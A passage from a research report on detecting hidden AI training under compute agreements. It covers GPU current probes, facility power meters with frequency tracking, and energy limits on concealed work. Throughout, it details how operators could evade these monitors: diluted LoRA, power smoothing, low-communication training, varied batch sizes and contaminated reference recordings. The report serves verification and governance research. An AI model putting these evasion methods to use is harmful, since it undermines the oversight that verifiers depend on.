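Both quantities refer to the strength of the current's fluctuations. If the strength is normally 10 units and falls to 3.2 for 20 milliseconds, the depth is 0.68, which was typical of diluted LoRA. The rule changes the label from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 across versions of the classifier. Most of the signal during the dip must also lie below 10 kilohertz. This excludes moments when the chip is idle, because an idle chip's signal is mostly high-frequency noise.

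Gargiulo and Kulp chose thresholds at which the rule added no false alarms on the ordinary recordings. On recordings they had not used to set the thresholds, the rule raised one version's false alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points and another's by 2.5.

The rate could be higher on a real server. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports GPU power measurements from 405 runs of language model inference and 1,788 runs of fine-tuning. Power fell when a GPU moved from prefill to decode, so a server that mostly runs prefill, with short bursts of decode, might produce dips that resemble updates.

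In diluted LoRA, the update that produces the dip took about 50 milliseconds, or 1% of each five-second recording. Even a large adapter with 0.7 billion weights would have to move only about 20 GB to and from memory in an update, which takes an H200 about 4 milliseconds. Much of the dip probably comes from the chip waiting between many small operations. If so, more efficient training software could shorten it even if nobody was trying to hide anything.

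### What the disguises cost

Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that slowing training by 20% might be enough to make it look like inference. Every disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by more than that, and three of the four still failed almost every time. But Gargiulo and Kulp present their disguises as a starting point, not a thorough search, so an operator might find one that slows training less.

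These losses may not apply to much larger models. Splitting up the update reduced throughput by 56% for a 4-billion-weight model, 34% for a 14-billion-weight model and 28% for a 21-billion-weight mixture of experts. Throttling reduced it by about 40% for all four models. If the loss from splitting kept shrinking as models grew, hiding the update this way would reduce throughput least for the models that an agreement is most likely to cover.

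The figures for diluted LoRA understate how much the disguise slows training, because they compare its speed with that of full fine-tuning, and ordinary LoRA is generally faster. If ordinary LoRA ran 1.5 times as fast as full fine-tuning, the largest loss of speed would be 80% instead of 69%. The operator would also have to accept LoRA's limits on what a model can learn.

### Checking against declared work

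A general classifier is trained on the verifier's own examples, which might come from different chips, models and software than the operator's. Scher and Thiergart suggest temporary access to the operator's code, which would avoid this problem. Inspectors would record the chips' power draw while confirming that they were doing permitted work. After that, the verifier would only need to check that the power draw still matched the recording.

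Kimpson tested a version of this idea using a language model with 168 million weights and 23.4 hours of current recordings from an H200. The detector learned only from decode, prefill and idle time, which represented the work an operator had declared. It used an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly divides the data at random. A window of current that differs from the rest is isolated after only a few divisions, which gives it a high score. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the score at which the detector flags a window.

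The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, though it had not learned from any examples of training. In some of these windows, the training was disguised in one of five ways, such as running it alongside inference, making its timing irregular or capping the chip's power.

In a test of continuous monitoring, training alternated with declared inference. The monitor found all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 of them, the alarm was already on when training began. Kimpson counted these 47 as found because the monitor had flagged no more than a fifth of the windows between episodes.

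The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm occurred while it was idle. Decode ran for less than half an hour and produced no alarms, but this is too short to rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. The false alarm test included no prefill.

The margin between permitted and forbidden work was also narrow. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training, open training and undeclared non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only in the first window of each decode run. The same work could look different on another day. In a smaller test, a detector trained on part of one decode run flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode on other days. A verifier would therefore need to record over several days.

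### When the reference recording is wrong

When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings of declared work, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. A gap like this in the recordings makes the monitor useless, but the verifier can at least see that something is wrong.

Contaminated recordings are more dangerous. If training takes place while the verifier is recording, the detector can learn to classify training as permitted work. It may then miss hidden training without raising more false alarms than usual, so a lack of alarms is not evidence that the detector works.

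The verifier can reduce this risk by supervising the recording and by later running known examples of training to check that the monitor responds. These examples need to resemble the disguises an operator might use, because in some of Kimpson's tests a faulty monitor caught nearly all undisguised training but completely missed a disguised run. Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors check each warhead against a reference item and the hard part is showing that the reference item is genuine.

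Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could run the declared work on its own similar hardware. This would prevent the operator from training during the recording, but the hardware might contain a hidden backdoor. They also warn that an operator might find a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours with the same physical signature, leaving time for other work.

### Recognising training or recognising a departure

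| | Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier | Kimpson's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Training, inference, other work and known disguises | Declared work only |
| Meaning of an alarm | The current looks like training | The current does not look like declared work |
| Permitted work missing from its examples | May pass or may look like training | Sets off the alarm |
| Main gap in the tests | Decode | Diluted LoRA |

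Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings and tested it on the new recordings. The version trained on disguised workloads detected every run in which training and inference ran side by side, but it also labelled all the declared prefill as training. The version trained only on ordinary workloads wrongly flagged just 2.4% of the prefill, but it missed one of the three hidden runs completely. A verifier could not have predicted these results from the examples used to train the classifiers.

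This comparison is not entirely fair to the original classifier. Kimpson's rebuilt version reached 91% accuracy on the original recordings instead of 97%, and the two studies filtered the current differently. Kimpson's language model was also far smaller than any in Gargiulo and Kulp's data.

A classifier can do much better when it is trained on recordings from the GPU it will monitor. Kimpson trained one on declared work, training, disguises and non-AI programs recorded from the same GPU, and it came close to matching the detector based on declared work. It raised three alarms during the half-hour of decode, while the detector raised none. But it raised no alarm during undeclared non-AI work, when the detector's alarm was on almost the whole time.

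That alarm is useful if the agreement requires an operator to declare everything it runs, because undeclared scientific computing is then a breach or at least a reason to ask questions. On a public cloud, where thousands of customers run whatever they like, nobody could record every permitted program in advance, so a verifier would have to rely on a classifier. Kimpson's method is better suited to an inference site that serves a few models, though the verifier would still have to make new recordings whenever the operator introduced a type of work with a different pattern of current.

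Neither study tested diluted LoRA on a server that also decodes. That combination matters for any rule against fine-tuning existing models, because diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise to detect and decoding is a normal part of serving a language model.

### From one GPU to a cluster

In a cluster, the chips share the work of the optimizer update, so each one finishes its part sooner. In the earlier example, 64 H200s update a 70-billion-weight model in about 6.4 milliseconds. Gargiulo and Kulp's rule averages the fluctuations over a 20-millisecond period. If the fluctuations fell by 68% for only 6.4 milliseconds, the average would fall by about 22%, a smaller drop than any threshold they used. A verifier could shorten the averaging period, but would have to measure the false alarm rate again.

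Other events in a cluster may produce longer dips. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that during training on eight servers, power fell on all of them when they exchanged updates or loaded new data. Power also dipped on individual servers at other times, probably while they waited for results from the others. Wang and colleagues found that power falls close to its resting level when a program saves a copy of the model. These dips could make training easier to recognise, but a detector built from single-GPU data has not been trained on most of them.

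More chips produce more false alarms. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 a day. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raised alarms at the same time, as they should during a large training run. But a software update across the site could also change the current drawn by thousands of chips at once. Neither study measured how often alarms coincide.

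**Installing the probes** may also be harder in large training clusters. The H200 in Kimpson's study was a plug-in card with its own power cable. Large clusters often use GPU modules that plug directly into a shared board, usually eight to a board, and have no power cables of their own. A probe on the board's supply would record the combined current of all eight, and Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs.

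The encouraging results that Rahman and Tajdari obtained with several GPUs came from the chips' own counters, and no equivalent exists for current probes.

The current drawn by one GPU also cannot show how large a training run is. The same trace could come from a small experiment on that chip or from one of thousands of chips training a frontier model. To enforce a cap on training, the verifier would also have to determine which chips were working together and for how long.

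## What a power meter at the facility shows

During a large training run, a data centre's power demand can rise and fall at every step, about once a second. A meter where electricity enters the site could track this rhythm without any access to the chips. In simulations, one tracking method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. But the rhythm appears because thousands of chips wait for one another, so newer training methods that need less waiting may weaken it. The meter also records total energy, which puts a loose upper limit on how much hidden work the chips could have done.

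### Why large training runs pulse

In ordinary large-scale training, no chip can start the next step until all the chips have exchanged their gradients. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled the resulting power draw as a cycle that repeats roughly once a second (1 hertz). In their model, computing fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. A site that drew 100 megawatts while computing would fall to about 70 megawatts during each exchange.

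The drop can be much deeper. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a site with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and attributes its power swings to communication that does not overlap with computation. Overlapping more of the two would speed up training and also reduce the swings.

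*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes the exchange as a spike in power instead of a drop. This disagreement matters little for detection, which depends on the pattern repeating. The same paper explains that when one job runs across several campuses, power use at every site follows the same cycle. A verifier with meters at two sites could therefore look for matching cycles.

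Public measurements at this scale are scarce. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, found that almost all simulation studies of such oscillations use load profiles that are synthetic or derived from computer telemetry. But the utility Dominion has a year of high-speed grid measurements that show a cycle of about 0.40 hertz. Engineers first mistook the cycle for a grid stability problem, but the measurements showed that it came from computing work. Power swings from a computing workload can therefore reach the grid, although the measurements do not establish that this workload was training.

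### What it costs to train out of step

The rhythm is a contingent signature. Chips that train one model have to combine what they learn, but they do not have to do it after every step. The best-known alternative, DiLoCo, divides the chips into groups that each train their own copy of the model for a number of steps, often 30. The groups then combine their changes:

new shared weights = old shared weights − η × average of (old shared weights − group's weights)

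If η is 1, this simply averages the groups' weights. DiLoCo usually adds momentum, so that earlier changes also influence the new weights.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training at several model sizes. With eight groups, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher at 35 million weights but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two groups, DiLoCo was slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion weights and stayed ahead at 4 and 10 billion while cutting communication more than a hundredfold.

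Their results also allow a rough estimate of the extra computation needed to match ordinary training. Going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion weights took 3.4 times the computation and lowered the loss of ordinary training by 0.134. At 2.4 billion weights, the loss with eight groups was 0.025 higher than with ordinary training, so closing the gap would take roughly a quarter more computation. With four groups, it would take about 6% more.

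Other comparisons are less favourable. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), ordinary training reached a loss of 2.723, DiLoCo 2.802 and an improved version 2.784. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that every low-communication method it tested got worse as the number of groups rose from 1 to 128. In *DistP*, Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026) add that these methods have more settings to tune, and that the best settings change with the number of groups. Their rules for carrying settings over from small models reduce the tuning needed, but they tested the rules only up to 823 million weights.

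DiLoCo's groups still wait for one another when they combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, removes this wait too. Each group sends its changes to a central program and keeps training. A 5-billion-weight model trained this way on a trillion tokens, with eight groups, averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training.

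Honest operators have good reasons to use decoupled training, so a verifier could not treat a missing site-wide rhythm as a sign of evasion. In the same study's simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. *PowerScale* (2026) reports that letting clusters run without waiting for one another cut the time to reach a given accuracy by 31% and the energy by 32%.

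But these methods do not remove the rhythm completely, because the chips inside each group still work in step. If *M* equal groups drift out of step with one another, their swings partly cancel, and the combined swing is typically 1/√*M* of the original. Eight groups would leave about 35% of it and 100 groups about 10%. An operator trying to hide the rhythm would therefore want many small groups, but models trained with these methods learn worst in that setup. The verifier could recover the full swing by metering each group separately, if it knew which chips worked together.

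### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues tested how well a verifier could detect this rhythm at a single meter. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated every power trace. They based the training simulation on Ko and Zhu's model and built the inference simulation themselves. In each simulated site, one main job takes 90% of the peak power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The detector classifies the main job as training or inference from five minutes of readings.

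The obvious method is to look for a strong swing at one fixed frequency. It works poorly because the length of a training step changes. Every step waits for the slowest chip, and an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, which follows a frequency as it moves:

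1. Cut the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and measure the strength of the power swings at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz in each frame.
2. Give each frequency a score, which is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame.
3. Choose one frequency per frame so that the scores add up to as much as possible, after subtracting one point for every move to a neighbouring frequency.

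The result for the whole trace is

V = (sum of the scores − number of moves) / 36

A frequency 7.4 times as strong as the median earns 2 points, so following it when it moves is worth the one-point penalty. Random fluctuations rarely stay strong along such a path. In the researchers' example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one quickly by keeping only the best route to each frequency at each frame.

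With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of traces, the tracker detected all undisguised training when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% when it drifted by 1.5 hertz. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of training when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 hertz.

### The meter it needs

A suitable meter takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second. It fell to 32% with a one-second averaging time, because each average covers a whole cycle at 1 hertz and the highs and lows cancel out. Many meters filter out fast changes before sampling and would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range of frequencies.

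Power readings that data centres already collect may be too slow. At the site with 83,000 chips, the power supply in each rack averages its readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs them only every few seconds. Some grid instruments are fast enough. Cheerla describes units that report 30 or 60 times a second, like those that produced Dominion's record.

The range of frequencies the tracker searches may matter more than the meter. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that large runs take between 0.7 and 2 seconds per step. In the earlier example of 6,400 H200s, a batch of 10 million tokens takes 1.6 seconds, within that range. A batch of 30 million tokens takes 4.9 seconds, or about 0.2 hertz, which is below the lowest frequency the tracker searches. This larger batch is at the critical batch size, so the run takes about 50% longer. The verifier could search lower frequencies by using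 longer frames. It might also detect the slow cycle at two and three times its basic frequency, where a wave with sharp edges has weaker swings.

### Hiding from the tracker

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, at 46 settings in total. The tracker still detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. It detected every run even when the main job's share of the power fell to 20%, and also when the operator raised power during the exchange to make the drop shallower. Random idle time hid at most 24% of five-minute traces.

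Only one disguise did much better: greatly varying how much data goes into each step, which costs learning instead of speed. The researchers tested two versions:

| | Wide variation, larger average batch | Wide variation, same average batch |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute traces that escaped | 55% | 73% |
| Day-long runs that escaped | None | 13% |
| Extra computation to reach the same loss | 267% | 93% |

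The last row comes from real training, but of a model with only 30 million weights, on 400 million tokens and a single A100. Adjusting the optimizer to suit the disguise reduced the 93% to 81%. The figure could be quite different for a frontier model.

The day-long results use a test that accumulates evidence. For each five-minute trace, the verifier calculates *p*, the share of training-free traces that score at least as high, and converts it to

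e = 1 / (2√*p*)

It multiplies these values as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A trace with a score that only 1% of training-free traces reach multiplies the product by 5, while a trace with the lowest possible score halves it. On training-free traces, *e* averages 1, so the product has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever passing 1,000. This avoids the frequent false alarms of the five-minute test, which would raise about three a day at a 1% false-alarm rate.

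With the cheaper disguise, the accumulated test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Longer monitoring would catch few of the remaining 13%, because for nearly all of them the product does not grow on average.

That 13% is also an average over the simulation's randomly chosen rhythms. The runs hardest to detect had basic frequencies between about 0.9 and 1.3 hertz. An operator that knew this could choose its step length accordingly and would probably escape detection more often.

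Splitting the run into groups adds less overhead than this disguise. By the rough estimate above, it takes a quarter more computation with eight groups. Kimpson and colleagues exclude training without a shared step, so the 93% is the overhead of the best disguise they found for synchronous training, and other methods may hide the rhythm with less.

### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

Operators may also weaken the rhythm for reasons other than concealment. Cheerla reports that the utility Southern Company limits a facility's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. A 100-megawatt site whose power dropped by 30% at every step would probably exceed that limit.

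The site with 83,000 chips used software to smooth its power swings. A small program gives the arithmetic units useless work whenever the training program leaves them idle. The operator reports that this completely removed the pulses caused by training and slowed the work by less than 3%. It also uses more electricity. Filling a 30% drop in power that lasts a third of each cycle would add about 11% to the energy used.

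This result seems to conflict with the facility study, in which the tracker caught every run that raised power during the exchange. Perhaps pulses too small to see on a chart of the whole site still stand out in a narrow range of frequencies. The simulated smoothing may also have been less complete than real smoothing. A recording from a smoothed cluster would show which explanation is right. The answer matters greatly because a 3% slowdown is too small to deter smoothing. The facility study also leaves out energy stores large enough to flatten the load.

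### Loads that look like training

The tracker detects a repeating pattern, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model and tested three classifiers on them. Each classifier could perfectly separate ordinary training from ordinary inference, but each flagged at least 97% of the traces from every simulated load as training.

| Simulated load | Does it train a model? | Flagged as training |
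|---|---|---|
| Full training steps with the updates discarded | No | 100% |
| Gradients computed but never used | No | 97% to 100% |
| Non-AI program with a similar cycle | No | 100% |
| Power controller that switches back and forth | No | 100% |
| Inference requests that arrive in regular waves | No | 100% |
| Training that takes half the site's power | Yes | 100% |
| Training with very irregular step times | Yes | 47% to 100% |

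Part of this result follows from the simulation's design. The researchers gave the load with discarded updates exactly the same power trace as training, so no classifier could have told the two apart. The first two loads also perform most of the computation that training requires, and an inspector would want to know about either.

The last three non-training loads are a bigger problem because an honest site could produce them. The researchers measured a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz on an A100, caused by the card's own power management. That range includes the 0.40 hertz in Dominion's record. But controllers on separate chips should not be synchronised, so the combined swing of 10,000 chips would be about 100 times that of one chip, compared with 10,000 times for synchronised training. Groups of servers that do only prefill, or that work through a large set of stored questions, may be harder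 to rule out.

Gravitational-wave researchers face the same difficulty and keep lists of the frequencies their own instruments produce. A verifier would need access to the equipment at each site to make such a list. An operator that learned the list could run its training at one of the excluded frequencies.

The false alarm rates also depend on simulated inference that nobody has checked against a real site. Before relying on the tracker, a verifier would have to set the tracker's threshold using recordings from a period when the verifier knew no large training run was under way.

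### How much hidden work the energy allows

The limits on hidden work given earlier, from 1.16 times a machine's capacity down to 0.059, come from a separate study by Kimpson and colleagues. They assumed a perfect meter and an operator who really did the declared work.

The calculation starts from the energy per operation, which ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in the researchers' A100 tests. Those tests did not vary the voltage. Energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.9 to 1.1 volts would increase the energy by about half.

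Suppose the verifier has confirmed that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers. The measured range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and the verifier has to accept any total up to the top of it. An operator that does the declared work at 1.10 saves 1.09 picojoules on each operation and can spend the saving on hidden 8-bit work at 0.51. Uncertainty about the chip's overhead, the power it uses for everything except arithmetic, adds 41 watts, or about 0.13 picojoules for every operation the chip could have done. If the declared work fills a share h of the chip's capacity, the energy therefore allows hidden work of up to

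(1.09 × h + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14h + 0.26

as a multiple of that capacity. The hidden work also needs time on the chip. An A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the remaining time allows at most

2 × (1 − h)

The first limit rises with h and the second falls. They meet at h = 0.42, where both allow hidden work of 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity.

This calculation is cautious because it assumes the operator has the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work all at once. The researchers therefore also built a real example, in which two programs did the same declared work in ten seconds. One used data that took a lot of energy to process and then sat idle, while the other used data that took little energy and filled the spare time with 8-bit work. The second program stayed within the energy the verifier would accept while hiding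 work worth up to 0.41 times the chip's capacity. The true limit in these conditions is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, though an operator free to change the voltage might hide more.

Further restrictions bring the limit down. Each row of the table keeps those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a multiple of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
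| The energy of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much per operation as real language model layers | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and in use, which narrows its overhead | 0.059 |

The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on what the operator wants to hide. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which is useless for training a model. When the researchers ran a layer of a real language model in 8-bit form on ordinary text, it took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. They tested only two versions of that layer, so other useful work might use less energy per operation.

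Even under the lowest limit, a large site could hide a lot of training. If the limit applied equally to every chip, a site with 100,000 A100s could hide about 1.8×10^18 operations per second, enough to finish Shavit's example training run of 10^25 operations in about nine weeks. The researchers did not extend their calculation from one chip to a whole site, where the operator could also choose how to divide declared and hidden work among the machines.

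Newer chips may loosen the limit. A GB300 is six times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16, so the time limit would rise from 2 × (1 − h) to 6 × (1 − h) when 4-bit work is hidden behind declared 16-bit work. The energy limit would need new measurements. Kimpson and colleagues also calculated a lower figure, 0.66 instead of 1.16, by assuming that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers. That assumption is hard to defend on recent hardware because Nvidia has pretrained models in 4-bit.

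### What kind of work and how much

The rhythm of a site's power draw can distinguish training from serving customers even when both use the same total energy. Suppose one site trains a model, drawing 100 megawatts for two-thirds of each second and 70 for the rest, while another serves customers at a steady 90 megawatts. Both use 90 megawatt-hours in an hour, but only the training site's draw rises and falls every second.

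The rhythm is a poor guide to the amount of training. The depth of each drop in power depends on how well the program overlaps communication with computation, so a large, efficient run could show smaller drops than a smaller, badly written one. The rhythm alone might justify an inspection under a ban on training, but enforcing a cap would also require the energy total or some other record of the run's size.

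The two readings also fail in different ways. Low-energy arithmetic can keep a site's energy total within the declared range, but the chips still wait for one another, so the power draw keeps its rhythm. Smoothing can hide that rhythm, but it adds to the total through useless work or losses in an energy store. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier could also learn more about the amount of work from the moment-to-moment record, because real chips can change their power only so fast. They have not yet calculated how far that would lower the limit.
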